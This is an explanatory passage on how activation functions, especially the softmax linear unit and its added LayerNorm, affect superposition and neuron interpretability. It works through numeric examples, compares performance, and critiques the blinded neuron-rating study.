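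The networks were again autoencoders, and only the activation function differed. Bird avoided classifiers because a classifier usually has one output per class, which could favour certain axes. The activation vectors tended to gather into separate clusters arranged around the axes with ordinary tanh, but to stay spread out continuously with the symmetric version. Bird repeated the comparison with variants of leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of removing them. Some variants treated the neurons alike, others also treated positive and negative values alike, and others treated all directions alike. Because leaky ReLU has a very different shape from tanh, Bird concludes that a function's symmetry is the main predictor of clustering.

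The rotation-symmetric networks could still have formed clusters, because their biases can single out directions if fitting the data requires it, but they lost the tendency to form them around the neurons' axes in particular. In preliminary results, clustering also correlated with higher reconstruction error. If this holds up, aligning features with neurons may make reconstruction less accurate even in a small autoencoder, though the correlation does not show that clustering caused the error.

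Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, goes further and treats individual neurons as a by-product of the choice of activation function. The argument rests on an identity. If $f$ treats all directions alike, then $f(Rx) = Rf(x)$ for any rotation or reflection $R$. Any square weight matrix can be factored as $W = R\Lambda Q^{\mathsf T}$, where $R$ and $Q$ are rotations or reflections and $\Lambda$ is diagonal, so

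$$f(Wh + b) = R\, f\bigl(\Lambda Q^{\mathsf T} h + R^{\mathsf T} b\bigr).$$

The next layer can absorb $R$. If $h$ is the output of a symmetric activation function, the previous layer can absorb $Q^{\mathsf T}$. Only $\Lambda$ then remains between them, connecting each neuron to just one other, and the network still computes exactly the same function. Doing this to alternate layers removes almost half the weights of a deep network of constant width.

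In such a network, one must choose a set of axes before judging whether a neuron is polysemantic, and an equally valid choice may give a different answer. Bird proposes looking for the most readable axes after training with independent component analysis, a standard method for separating mixed signals.

A rotation-symmetric activation function also limits what a layer can compute, because it multiplies the whole vector by a single number. It can't remove the false −0.3 in the first example and leave the 1 unchanged, because it scales both by the same factor. Bird warns that a symmetric version of a familiar function may not perform as well as the original. These functions are more useful as evidence about why features align with neurons than as a way to make neurons readable.

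### Properties that might reduce mixing

Elhage and colleagues list five architectural properties that could plausibly make neurons less polysemantic, three of which directly concern the activation function. They expected that reducing polysemanticity might harm performance, and hoped to find a change that reduced it without doing so.

Activation sparsity means that only a few neurons are active on any one input. This matters because a polysemantic neuron is ambiguous by itself, and other neurons have to fire to show which feature is present. For example, a layer of 100 neurons can distinguish 4,950 features if each feature activates a different pair of neurons, with every neuron responding to 99 features. But each feature then needs two active neurons. If only one neuron could be active at a time, the layer could distinguish only 100 features (leaving aside differences in activation strength).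 Superposition depends on having more active neurons than active features, and activation sparsity narrows that gap. It doesn't rule out polysemantic neurons, since one neuron can still fire for two features and leave the ambiguity unresolved.

Lateral inhibition, a term from neuroscience, can make activations sparse by having activity in one neuron reduce activity in the others. A simple version subtracts the layer's average from every neuron and then applies ReLU. An input of $(5, 1, 1, 1)$ has an average of 2 and becomes $(3, 0, 0, 0)$, so only the strongest neuron stays active. An input of $(2, 2, 2, 2)$ becomes all zeros, and whatever the four neurons represented together is lost. Elhage and colleagues caution that the design has to leave a few neurons clearly more active than the rest, since otherwise all the neurons may reduce one another to small values.

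The third property is weight sparsity, where most connections are zero. Suppose that feature A in one layer should activate feature B in the next with strength 1. If each feature has its own neuron, a single weight of 1 is enough. If each is spread evenly over four neurons, the same connection needs 16 weights of 0.25. A penalty on the number of nonzero weights, or on the sum of their absolute values, is therefore lower when each feature has its own neuron. Ordinary weight decay penalises squared weights, which add up to 1 in both cases, so it does not favour either arrangement.

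This argument requires meaningful axes at both ends of the connection. In a transformer, MLP neurons read from and write to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore considered weight sparsity a poor fit for standard transformers.

The fourth property, superlinearity, means that the activation function's output grows more than proportionally to its input, as with $\text{ReLU}(x)^2$ and $\exp(x)$. *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing* (Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the effect as amplifying relatively high activations and suppressing relatively low ones. For instance, squaring turns inputs of 2 and 1 into 4 and 1. Because this happens to each neuron separately, it favours features concentrated on one neuron.

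Take a feature of strength 1. It can lie on one neuron, or it can be spread over four neurons at 0.5 each, which gives a vector of the same length. The next layer reads the spread version with a weight of 0.5 on each neuron. The last column shows what happens when two features of strength 1 lie on the same neuron and occur together:

| Activation function | One neuron | Spread over four neurons | Two features on one neuron |
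|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 | 2 |
| $x^2$ | 1 | 4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 4 |

Spreading a feature evenly over $N$ neurons doesn't change its strength under ReLU, but under $x^2$ it reduces the strength to $1/\sqrt N$ of the original. The feature keeps half its strength at four neurons and a tenth at 100.

The network can compensate by doubling the weights with which it reads the four neurons, but this also doubles the interference from other features. If another feature drives one of those neurons to 1, it adds 0.5 to the reading under ReLU. Under $x^2$ with doubled weights it adds 1, as much as the feature itself. The network can instead make the inputs $\sqrt2$ times as large, which keeps the interference at the ReLU level as long as the features don't occur together. The penalty for spreading a rare feature over a few neurons may therefore be mild. The factor needed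 grows with the number of neurons and is about 3.2 for 100 neurons.

The last column of the table shows a second reason to expect less mixing when neurons square their input. If two features, each with value 1, share a neuron, a ReLU outputs their sum, 2, while squaring outputs $(1+1)^2 = 4$. This extra error appears whenever both features are present, so it matters little for unrelated rare features, which seldom occur together.

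*Softmax Linear Units (SoLU)*, a set of Chinese reading notes on the paper, questions whether suppressing spread-out features is enough to show that overlapping features are suppressed too. The doubt is reasonable because a neuron that carries all of both "cat" and "car" avoids the penalty on spreading, and the two rarely occur together. However, later layers can't determine from that neuron's output which of the two is present. If a second neuron responds to cats to distinguish them from cars, "cat" is spread over two neurons and the penalty applies again. Superlinearity would therefore discourage mixed neurons mainly when the network needs to distinguish their meanings.

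A superlinear activation function does not always tie features to neurons, either. In the squaring network that Scherlis and colleagues analysed, the output is the sum of the squared activations, which is the squared length of the activation vector. Rotating the vector does not change its length, so nothing in the network favours aligning features with neurons, even though it squares each neuron separately. Any tendency for features to align with neurons therefore depends on both the activation function and how the next layer uses its output.

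*Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises work by Hollard and colleagues on vision networks with fewer than 1.5 million parameters. They found that superlinear activation functions, and designs that pass information through narrow layers, made interference between features worse and limited how much accuracy improved with size. This doesn't contradict the argument above, because interference is a different quantity from the number of meanings a neuron has. A very small network may also have to mix features whatever its activation function, in which case superlinearity would make the mixing more harmful without removing it.

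The fifth property is having more neurons for a given amount of computation or number of parameters. If a shortage of neurons causes mixing, a bigger model may not fix it, because a more capable model may also represent more features. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest looking for designs that use less computation or fewer parameters per neuron. In a standard MLP layer attached to a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, each neuron has 8,192 weights, half for reading from the stream and half for writing to it. If each neuron needed only a small fraction of those weights, the layer could have many more neurons with the same number of parameters.

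The softmax linear unit multiplies each neuron's input by a softmax taken over the layer. It combines lateral inhibition with approximate sparsity and superlinearity. This change to the activation function leaves the two weight matrices the same size, so researchers can compare the resulting model directly with an ordinary one.

### Toy comparisons of activation functions

Two small studies have swapped activation functions in the autoencoder from *Toy Models of Superposition*. *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* (Lad and Kostolansky, 2023) compared ReLU, GeLU, SiLU (a smooth function much like GeLU), sigmoid, tanh and SoLU. One version of the network compressed ten features of decreasing importance into five dimensions, and another compressed two features into one dimension.

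In ReLU networks, sparse features shared dimensions, as earlier work had found. GeLU and SiLU networks generally put at most two features on a dimension, with one dominant, and left considerably more dimensions unshared when features were very sparse. Sigmoid networks mixed features throughout as soon as there was any sparsity.

Tanh almost eliminated sharing, but it did so by leaving out the less important features. Feature values in this task are never negative, so ReLU can remove negative interference by turning −0.3 into 0, while tanh turns it into −0.29. The tanh network therefore behaves almost like a linear one, which gains nothing from storing more features than it has dimensions.

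SoLU, which Elhage and colleagues designed to reduce mixing, produced some superposition of every feature at every level of sparsity. In *Minor interpretability exploration #2*, an exploratory project that extended the comparison to 26 activation functions besides ReLU, SoLU gave more superposition than ReLU for dense features and less for sparse ones, though the sparse features had many small overlaps. Squaring the ReLU made no significant difference. The project tentatively concludes that smooth, asymmetrical functions with no negative outputs favour superposition.

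The project also found that similar functions could produce very different amounts of superposition. Losses ranged from about 0.0001 to 0.001, and more superposition went with lower loss. The project's author considers the difference in loss small and takes the result as an encouraging sign that one can remove some superposition without giving up much performance, but a tenfold range is hard to call negligible.

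Other results are less dependable. The project started without hypotheses, and its author suspects that sigmoid's strange behaviour may be a bug or a rounding error. One function failed to converge, and another failed when features were dense. The write-up reports that GeLU produces less superposition than ReLU as sparsity increases, but also lists it among the functions with the most superposition.

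Both studies have a more basic limitation. The autoencoder applies its activation function only to the output, so nothing in the architecture favors aligning features with the coordinates of the compressed layer. The experiments show how the output function affects the number of features that share the compressed space, but they don't test whether superlinearity or competition among neurons in a hidden layer would tie features to those neurons. Applying the function only to the output may be why squaring the ReLU changed so little. It also makes the SoLU result hard to interpret, because the competition was between reconstructed features, several of which may need to be large at once. A closer test would apply each function to the hidden layer, as Elhage and colleagues did with ReLU, and give the network a task that requires the nonlinearity.

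## How the softmax linear unit works and performs

The softmax linear unit (SoLU) is a small change to GeLU, which *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) defines as a neuron's input $x$ times the probability that a standard normal random variable falls below $x$. With the sigmoid written as a fraction, the usual approximation is

$$\text{GeLU}(x) \approx x\cdot\frac{e^{1.7x}}{e^{1.7x}+e^{0}}.$$

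The fraction weighs the neuron's own input against a fixed alternative, zero. Elhage and colleagues weighed it against the inputs of all the neurons in the layer instead, which turns the sigmoid into a softmax, its natural extension from two options to many. They also dropped the constant. If $x$ now stands for the inputs of the whole layer, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the new function is $\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$, or for a single neuron

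$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\cdot\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

The softmax values are positive and add up to 1, so raising one neuron's input lowers the softmax values of all the others. A neuron's output in SoLU therefore depends on every input in the layer, whereas in ReLU or GeLU it depends only on the neuron's own input.

### Three small examples

Elhage and colleagues illustrate the function with layers of four neurons:

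| Inputs | Softmax | SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (0.476, 0.024, 0.476, 0.024) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.948, 0.017, 0.017, 0.017) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

For the input vector (4, 1, 4, 1), lateral inhibition raises the ratio of the strong neurons' values to the weak ones' from 4 to 80. The output is approximately sparse, though the weak neurons never reach exactly zero, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that such soft sparsity doesn't guarantee monosemantic neurons. The strong neurons also inhibit each other. Each gets just under half of the softmax total and so loses about half its value.

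The other two vectors show superlinearity, which penalises features spread over many neurons. An input of 4 on one neuron keeps 95 per cent of its value, while the same total spread over four neurons shrinks to a quarter. Part of this difference arises because (4, 0, 0, 0) is twice as long a vector as (1, 1, 1, 1). But (2, 0, 0, 0), which has the same length as (1, 1, 1, 1), still produces (1.42, 0, 0, 0), nearly three times as long as the output for (1, 1, 1, 1).

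Real layers have thousands of neurons, so the softmax can shrink outputs much more. Every neuron with an input of 0 adds 1 to the denominator. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a single input of 4 among zeros would give an output of 0.05 instead of 3.79, and a neuron would need an input of about 8.3 to keep half its value. A trained network can reduce this effect by making the inputs of idle neurons strongly negative, so that they add almost nothing to the denominator.

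### The cost of SoLU alone

In preliminary experiments, SoLU on its own seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Larger models lost more performance. Elhage and colleagues note that the superposition hypothesis predicts this result.

A more mundane explanation is that the outputs are too small. Because the softmax values add up to 1, the layer's outputs can't add up to more than its largest input, however many neurons are active. The network can't fully compensate by enlarging the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, since the shrinkage varies from token to token. If larger models have wider layers, with more neurons in each softmax, this might explain why they lost more performance.

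A machine translation experiment supports the more mundane explanation. In *A Study on ReLU and Softmax in Transformer*, Shen, Guo and colleagues (2023) replaced the ReLU in a German-to-English model with a plain softmax, without SoLU's multiplication by $x$. The model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 34.22 to 33.08. With ReLU, the variance of the MLP output was 27 per cent of the variance of the residual stream it was added to. With softmax it was 1 per cent, so the layer could hardly affect the result. Adding a LayerNorm after the layer raised the ratio to 34 per cent and the BLEU score to 34.21.

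Adding LayerNorm to softmax worked less well in wide layers. At 3,072 neurons or more, ReLU outperformed softmax with LayerNorm. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the concentration of the softmax, which gave over 85 per cent of its weight to the top 0.2 per cent of neurons. Flattening the softmax by raising its temperature had little effect on performance. Competition between neurons may therefore reduce performance independently of the scale of the outputs, although a plain softmax only roughly approximates SoLU.

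### What LayerNorm does to the arithmetic

Elhage and colleagues also added a LayerNorm between SoLU and the output matrix because they thought it might correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. The LayerNorm removed the performance penalty and preserved the interpretability gains. They later came to think that at least part of the performance improvement came from mixed features passing through as small activations.

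LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean $\mu$ and divides by its standard deviation $s$. Leaving out the learned scale and shift that usually follow,

$$\text{LN}(v) = \frac{v-\mu}{s}.$$

Multiplying $v$ by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies both $\mu$ and $s$ by $\alpha$, so $\text{LN}(\alpha v) = \text{LN}(v)$. The softmax denominator $S = \sum_j e^{x_j}$ is one positive number shared by the whole layer, and therefore cancels:

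$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{S}\,x\cdot e^{x}\right) = \text{LN}(x\cdot e^{x}).$$

With the LayerNorm in place, the model would give the same outputs if each neuron computed $x_i e^{x_i}$ from its own input. Neurons still compete, but only because LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could train a model with this exponential function and switch to SoLU afterwards, except for numerical problems such as $e^{12}$ being too large for a 16-bit half-precision number. The softmax denominator still matters for studying the neurons, because Elhage and colleagues interpret the activations before the LayerNorm.

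Four more small examples show which effects of SoLU survive:

| Inputs | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| (5, 1, −1, −1) | (4.89, 0.02, −0.00, −0.00) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.58, −0.58) |

SoLU shrinks the vector (1, 1, −1, −1) to less than a third of its length. The shrunken vector has a mean of 0.19, and each entry is 0.25 above or below it. The standard deviation is thus 0.25, so LayerNorm restores the original vector exactly. A feature spread over all four neurons in this pattern is therefore not penalized when it occurs alone.

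By contrast, LayerNorm maps a uniform vector such as (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) to zero, because every entry equals the mean. This hardly limits the network, which can spread its features in uneven patterns instead.

The inputs (5, 1, −1, −1) represent two features present on the same token: (4, 0, 0, 0), which has its own neuron, and (1, 1, −1, −1), which is spread across all four. The inputs to the second and third neurons differ by 2, but after LayerNorm the difference is only 0.01, so the spread-out feature has almost vanished. LayerNorm can reverse the shrinkage of a whole vector, but it can't restore a weak pattern when one neuron's activation is much larger than the rest.

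When activations are very small, the softmax denominator can still affect the outputs, because practical versions of LayerNorm add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons, half with inputs of 1 and half with inputs of −1. SoLU reduces the variance to about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, far below the common setting $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, so LayerNorm brings the values back only to about ±0.08 instead of ±1.

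In their larger models, Elhage and colleagues split each MLP layer across several processors and applied the softmax and LayerNorm separately to the neurons on each one, so neurons competed only with others on the same processor. In informal experiments, this had no substantial effect on performance or interpretability.

### Performance with LayerNorm

Making a model readable is easy if performance doesn't matter, since one could replace the whole network with a linear regression. Elhage and colleagues therefore tested whether SoLU could compete with a standard transformer. They trained pairs of models, with and without SoLU, from 1 layer up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the last. The larger sizes match those of an earlier series of Anthropic models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), where a 64-layer model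 has a residual stream with 8,192 coordinates.

A difference in loss is hard to judge by itself, so "Softmax Linear Units" converts it into an equivalent model size. The paper estimates how large a baseline model would have to be to match the SoLU model's loss, then divides that size by the SoLU model's actual size. In its hypothetical example, baseline models with 1 and 2 billion parameters have losses of 2.3 and 2.1, so a SoLU model with 1 billion parameters and a loss of 2.1 would count as twice its actual size.

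With the LayerNorm, every SoLU model performed as well as a baseline model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, and the figure for the 50-billion-parameter model was 1.01. In most cases the loss differed by no more than about 0.01 nats, out of a total of 1.6 to 3. A nat is the unit of loss measured with natural logarithms, and reducing the loss by 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 1 per cent higher on average. SoLU may do slightly better relative to the baseline as models grow, but Elhage and colleagues think the differences are more likely than not noise.

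For comparison, *Gompertz Linear Units* (2025) tested several activation functions in the small version of GPT-2. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was 17.85 with ReLU and 17.53 with GeLU, a gap of 0.018 nats between two commonly used functions. The usual difference between SoLU and the baseline is about half that. Without the LayerNorm, SoLU performed like a model 30 to 50 per cent smaller, which is a loss of roughly 0.07 to 0.14 nats if a 5 per cent change in size is worth 0.01 nats.

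Overall loss can hide weaknesses in particular skills, so the team also ran seven other tests:

- Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage
- ARC and OpenBookQA, two sets of school-level science questions
- TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions
- arithmetic problems
- MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects
- HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text

SoLU and baseline models performed similarly on most of the seven tests, but SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and baseline models at TriviaQA. Superposition might explain the TriviaQA result, since obscure facts are the sort of rare features that benefit most from sharing neurons. This is little more than a guess, because the tests showed only one difference in each direction.

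### How fair the comparison is

Elhage and colleagues didn't tune hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, for either the baseline or the SoLU models. Both used settings from earlier work on standard transformers. The researchers argue that this probably understates SoLU's performance, because its best settings may be different.

That is plausible, but settings from earlier work aren't always good for the baseline either. In *NormFormer*, Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021) found that the published learning rates for GPT-3 were three to five times too low on their data. For a standard model with 355 million parameters, a better rate reduced perplexity from 15.41 to 14.85, or 0.037 nats. An effect of that size would be much larger than the differences between SoLU and the baseline. The comparison shows that SoLU with LayerNorm performs similarly to a standard transformer, but not which is slightly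 better.

The extra LayerNorm creates a second problem, because it can help GeLU models too. Shleifer and colleagues proposed several additions to the transformer, including a LayerNorm in the same place, after the activation function. In a GeLU model with 125 million parameters, removing only this LayerNorm raised perplexity from 15.88 to 16.14, a loss increase of 0.016 nats. SoLU with LayerNorm could therefore match GeLU without it and still be slightly worse than GeLU with it. Elhage and colleagues trained a 16-layer model with the LayerNorm and without SoLU to study its neurons, but their performance comparison covers only SoLU models and ordinary baselines.

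Neither problem changes the practical conclusion. A gap of a few hundredths of a nat would be worth accepting for a large gain in interpretability, though Elhage and colleagues point out that even a small performance loss might deter companies that spend millions of dollars training a model. SoLU adds little computation, and with suitable GPU code it slowed training by less than 1 per cent. The LayerNorm may slow it more, since Shleifer and colleagues measured a slowdown of 2 to 6 per cent from theirs, with the smaller figure for the larger model.

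### Tests in other models

Two models with similar losses can still represent text differently. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared small SoLU and GeLU models by stitching them together. They joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, kept both fixed, and trained only a linear map between them. Feeding SoLU layers into GeLU layers raised the loss more than the reverse. Brown and colleagues suggest that the GeLU models' representations may contain more useful information, perhaps because SoLU reduces a layer's capacity.

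The asymmetry may have a simpler cause, which is that later SoLU layers are easier to feed through a learned map. In a control that stitched each model to an identical copy of itself, the SoLU pairs lost less than the GeLU pairs. This difference, combined with a fixed penalty for joining different kinds of model, would produce the same pattern even if both kinds of early layer carried equally useful information. The models had three or four layers and at most 13 million parameters, so the result may not hold for large ones.

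SoLU with LayerNorm greatly reduced accuracy in some small image classifiers. In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) found that it changed accuracy by only about 1 per cent in networks modelled on the recent ConvNeXt design. In networks modelled on MobileNetV2 and V3, designed for phones, accuracy fell by nearly 50 per cent. The drop depended partly on the normalisation already inside the networks. Replacing batch normalisation, which uses statistics from a whole batch of images, with LayerNorm reduced the drop to 17 per cent in the MobileNet designs, and from 42 to 4 per cent in a related design called MobileNeXt.

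Hollard and colleagues conclude that the worst-affected networks depend on interference between features, but the position of the LayerNorm could also have reduced accuracy. In their image classifiers, they applied SoLU and LayerNorm to the output of each block, just before it joins the residual stream. This forces each block to add a vector of roughly fixed size, even where it would otherwise have added almost nothing. In the language models, the output matrix comes after the LayerNorm and can still weaken or recombine what the neurons represent. Testing the LayerNorm alone in the same position would show how much of the damage comes from SoLU.

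## What the softmax linear unit made readable and what it hid

SoLU with LayerNorm reduces performance only slightly, so its value depends on whether people understand its neurons better. Elhage and colleagues tested this by rating neurons without knowing which model each one came from, and then explored the SoLU models more freely. They also found signs that LayerNorm lets a network keep using mixed features that barely show in the activations people inspect.

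### The blinded ratings

For each neuron, an evaluator saw about 20 text snippets, each a few paragraphs long, containing tokens on which the neuron fired strongly. Shades of red showed how active the neuron was on each token. The evaluator spent one to two minutes looking for a theme, and marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. The rule could be as narrow as the word "apple" or as broad as any phrase about music.

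The team drew 60 random neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from the matching baseline at each of five sizes (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers). Because the SoLU models also had an extra LayerNorm, the team added 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the LayerNorm but not SoLU, for a total of 660 neurons.

In the models with 1 to 40 layers, the evaluators marked about 35 per cent of baseline neurons and about 60 per cent of SoLU neurons as interpretable. In the largest pair, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the figures were 33 and 42 per cent. In the model with only the LayerNorm, the share was about halfway between those of its baseline and SoLU counterparts.

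*Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, points out that there were only three evaluators and asks for a repeat with a larger sample. Sampling error alone is easy to estimate. With 60 neurons per model, the standard error of the difference at one size is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35\times 0.65}{60}+\frac{0.60\times 0.40}{60}}\approx 0.088,$$

or 9 percentage points. The same calculation for the other comparisons gives:

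| Comparison | Gap (points) | Standard error | Gap ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU and baseline, one size up to 40 layers | 25 | 9 | 2.8 |
| SoLU and baseline, the four smaller sizes pooled | 25 | 4 | 5.7 |
| SoLU and baseline, 64 layers | 9 | 9 | 1.0 |
| LayerNorm only and baseline, 16 layers | about 12 | 9 | 1.4 |
| SoLU at the four smaller sizes and SoLU at 64 layers | 18 | 7 | 2.5 |

Chance can't plausibly explain the gain in the smaller models. At 64 layers, the data are compatible with no gain and barely compatible with a gain as large as in the smaller models. Based on the LayerNorm control, the extra LayerNorm might account for anywhere from none to nearly all of SoLU's benefit, and narrowing that range would require evaluating several hundred more neurons.

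Elhage and colleagues report that SoLU's benefit drops sharply at around 50 billion parameters. The best evidence is that the share of readable SoLU neurons fell from 60 to 42 per cent. They suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which people need more than two minutes to recognise. If so, baseline neurons should also have become harder to read, but their figure hardly changed. Something about very deep models or their training may instead weaken SoLU's effect. Giving the evaluators more time with the same neurons would help to distinguish these explanations.

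### What the evaluators could and could not see

The standard errors leave out differences between evaluators, which were large. One of the three marked only about 20 per cent of baseline neurons as interpretable, while the other two marked about 40 per cent. All three marked about 60 per cent of SoLU neurons as interpretable. When the team discussed this after unblinding the data, it seemed that the first evaluator had set a higher bar and was less willing to ignore small activations.

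Oddly, the stricter standard lowered only the baseline's figure. One possible reason is that SoLU makes small activations harder to see. The evaluators looked at activations after SoLU but before the LayerNorm. If a neuron's input is 4 on one token and 1 on another, GeLU would show the weaker token at about a fifth of the stronger one's strength. SoLU would show it at about an eightieth if the rest of the layer is similar on both tokens, and that looks almost white when activations are displayed in shades of red. A strict evaluator would then find little to object to in the SoLU neuron, even if it had learned the same weights as the GeLU neuron.

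SoLU also changes which tokens activate a neuron most strongly. A neuron gets a high value only where its input is large compared with those of the other neurons in its layer, so its top examples tend to be tokens on which few other neurons are strongly active. Both effects could raise the ratings without changing what the neuron does for the network. Blinding the raters doesn't prevent this, because the activations they are shown are themselves different. Rating the same neurons by their activations after the LayerNorm would have been a fairer comparison, because the output matrix receives those values.

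A neuron can also pass the 80 per cent rule while responding to something unrelated in four of the 20 snippets. If 15 per cent of its strong activations belong to a second topic, it passes about 83 per cent of the time. Rarer meanings may not appear in the snippets at all. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, clustered the strong activations of neurons in GPT-2 small, using the parts of the input that each neuron's weights pick out. In one neuron, the main behaviour outnumbered a second one by almost 50 to 1. Twenty random examples from such a neuron would miss the second behaviour about two times in three.

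Evaluators may also miss an interpretable neuron because they can't guess its simple rule in two minutes. The snippets showed where a neuron fired, so they seldom included cases where it should have fired and didn't. For example, a neuron that seems to detect music might respond only to concert reviews. Elhage and colleagues therefore claim only that more SoLU neurons look interpretable at first glance.

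### Neurons from a one-layer model

The team's freer exploration gives a better idea of what SoLU made readable. They began with a one-layer model, where one can check a neuron's apparent meaning against its weights. No later layer follows the MLP layer, so a neuron can affect the output only by changing the scores of possible next tokens. Apart from normalisation, neuron $i$ changes them by

$$\Delta\,\text{scores} = h_i\, W_U\, w^{\text{out}}_i .$$

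Here $h_i$ is the neuron's activation, $w^{\text{out}}_i$ is its column of the output matrix, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

One neuron appeared to fire precisely on base64, an encoding that writes binary data as strings of letters and digits. Multiplying out its weights showed that it raises the scores of mixed-case fragments and lowers those of common English words. So the neuron implements the rule that base64 text usually continues as base64. Other neurons responded to text in capitals, and to a number followed by a comma, as in the middle of "12,000".

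This agreement between the weights and the top examples is stronger evidence than a theme in the examples alone, because the weights are a separate source. But it supports only the neuron's main meaning. A second, weaker meaning would pass through the same output weights, and the calculation wouldn't reveal it.

### From tokens to concepts and back

In the larger models, the neurons differed by depth. Many neurons in early layers seem to assemble tokens into more natural units. For example, the tokeniser splits "Trending" into "Trend" and "ing", and one early neuron fires on "ing" when it completes that word. Others respond to only one meaning of a token. Elhage and colleagues found separate neurons for "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none of them fires on "die" in English or in the other two languages. The character "<" has separate neurons for Python, web markup and internet chat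 logs.

The middle layers contain more abstract neurons. One appears to fire on numerals and number words only when they give a number of people. Another seems to help with reading the columns of plain-text tables. Others respond to famous people or regions of the world, like neurons researchers had found in CLIP.

Late layers appear to reverse the work of the early ones, turning the word the model is about to produce back into tokens. One neuron in the last layer fires on "st" and raises the score of "rag", which helps spell "stragglers". Another fires on "n" and raises the score of "app", which helps spell "nappies". Such a neuron acts like an extra entry in the output vocabulary that is available only after certain tokens.

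Some neurons also seemed to split as models grew. A smaller model might have one neuron for hexadecimal numbers, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters. Similarly, larger models had neurons for individual German words that look like English ones, including "die", instead of one neuron for the whole group.

These examples are selected, and Elhage and colleagues say they are not very confident in most of their interpretations. They didn't run the same search on ordinary models, but they had earlier made almost no progress with the early layers of such models, and they attribute the difference to SoLU. Better tools may matter as much, since Arora and colleagues later traced readable circuits through the ordinary gated neurons of Llama 3.1 8B.

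### What reappears after the LayerNorm

The findings so far are based on activations before the LayerNorm. To see what the later parts of the network receive, the team compared examples from before and after the LayerNorm at all levels of activation. For neurons that seemed interpretable, many more of the examples after the LayerNorm were unrelated to the neuron's apparent meaning, especially at low activations.

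One member of the team then checked this more carefully for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", particularly in descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this pattern. At low activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. He did not sort the examples blind and checked only one neuron, but Elhage and colleagues considered the effect too striking to be an illusion.

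The small examples from the previous section show how this can happen. On a token where one neuron has all the input, that neuron outputs 3.79. On a token where four neurons share a pattern, two of them output 0.44, which is 12 per cent as much and easy to overlook. The LayerNorm changes these values to 1.73 and 1, so the second is now 58 per cent of the first.

Elhage and colleagues propose that SoLU creates two tiers of features. Upper-tier features align with neurons and dominate the layer whenever they are present. The rest are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only on tokens where no aligned feature is active, because the LayerNorm then scales up the activations that SoLU had shrunk. Someone who inspects only the activations before the LayerNorm sees the upper tier and may believe the layer has no other features. The spread-out features may even be harder to study than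 they would be in an ordinary model.

The sorting exercise can't establish that the network uses the lower tier, because LayerNorm would amplify noise just as it would a useful feature. Showing that the weak activations matter requires interfering with them and checking whether predictions get worse.

Bagiński and colleagues tried this in a one-layer SoLU model during a hackathon and found no compelling evidence for hidden features. They took the weakest tenth of activations before the LayerNorm, removed the corresponding values after it one at a time, and looked for any whose removal raised the loss by an unusual amount. No group stood out. But if a feature is spread over hundreds of neurons, removing one value should raise the loss only slightly, so hidden features could easily produce the same result. Removing all the weak activations on a token together would be a better test.

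In their other main test, Bagiński and colleagues looked for tokens where the MLP layer mattered but no single neuron was far above the average, and checked whether the LayerNorm enlarged activations more there. They found no difference, but they used the ratio of mean values after and before the LayerNorm, which is a poor measure of enlargement because LayerNorm first shifts every vector's mean to zero. They warn that they worked quickly and didn't check their results carefully, and they leave the question open.

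### Why did performance come back?

Elhage and colleagues also call the recovery in performance the first real evidence, though circumstantial, for superposition over other explanations of polysemantic neurons. The performance penalty appeared when SoLU discouraged features from spreading over neurons and vanished when the LayerNorm let such features through again, as one would expect if networks do better with superposition.

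However, the LayerNorm also corrected the scale of SoLU's small outputs. This correction alone could explain much of the recovery in performance without any hidden features, as it seems to in Shen and colleagues' translation model.

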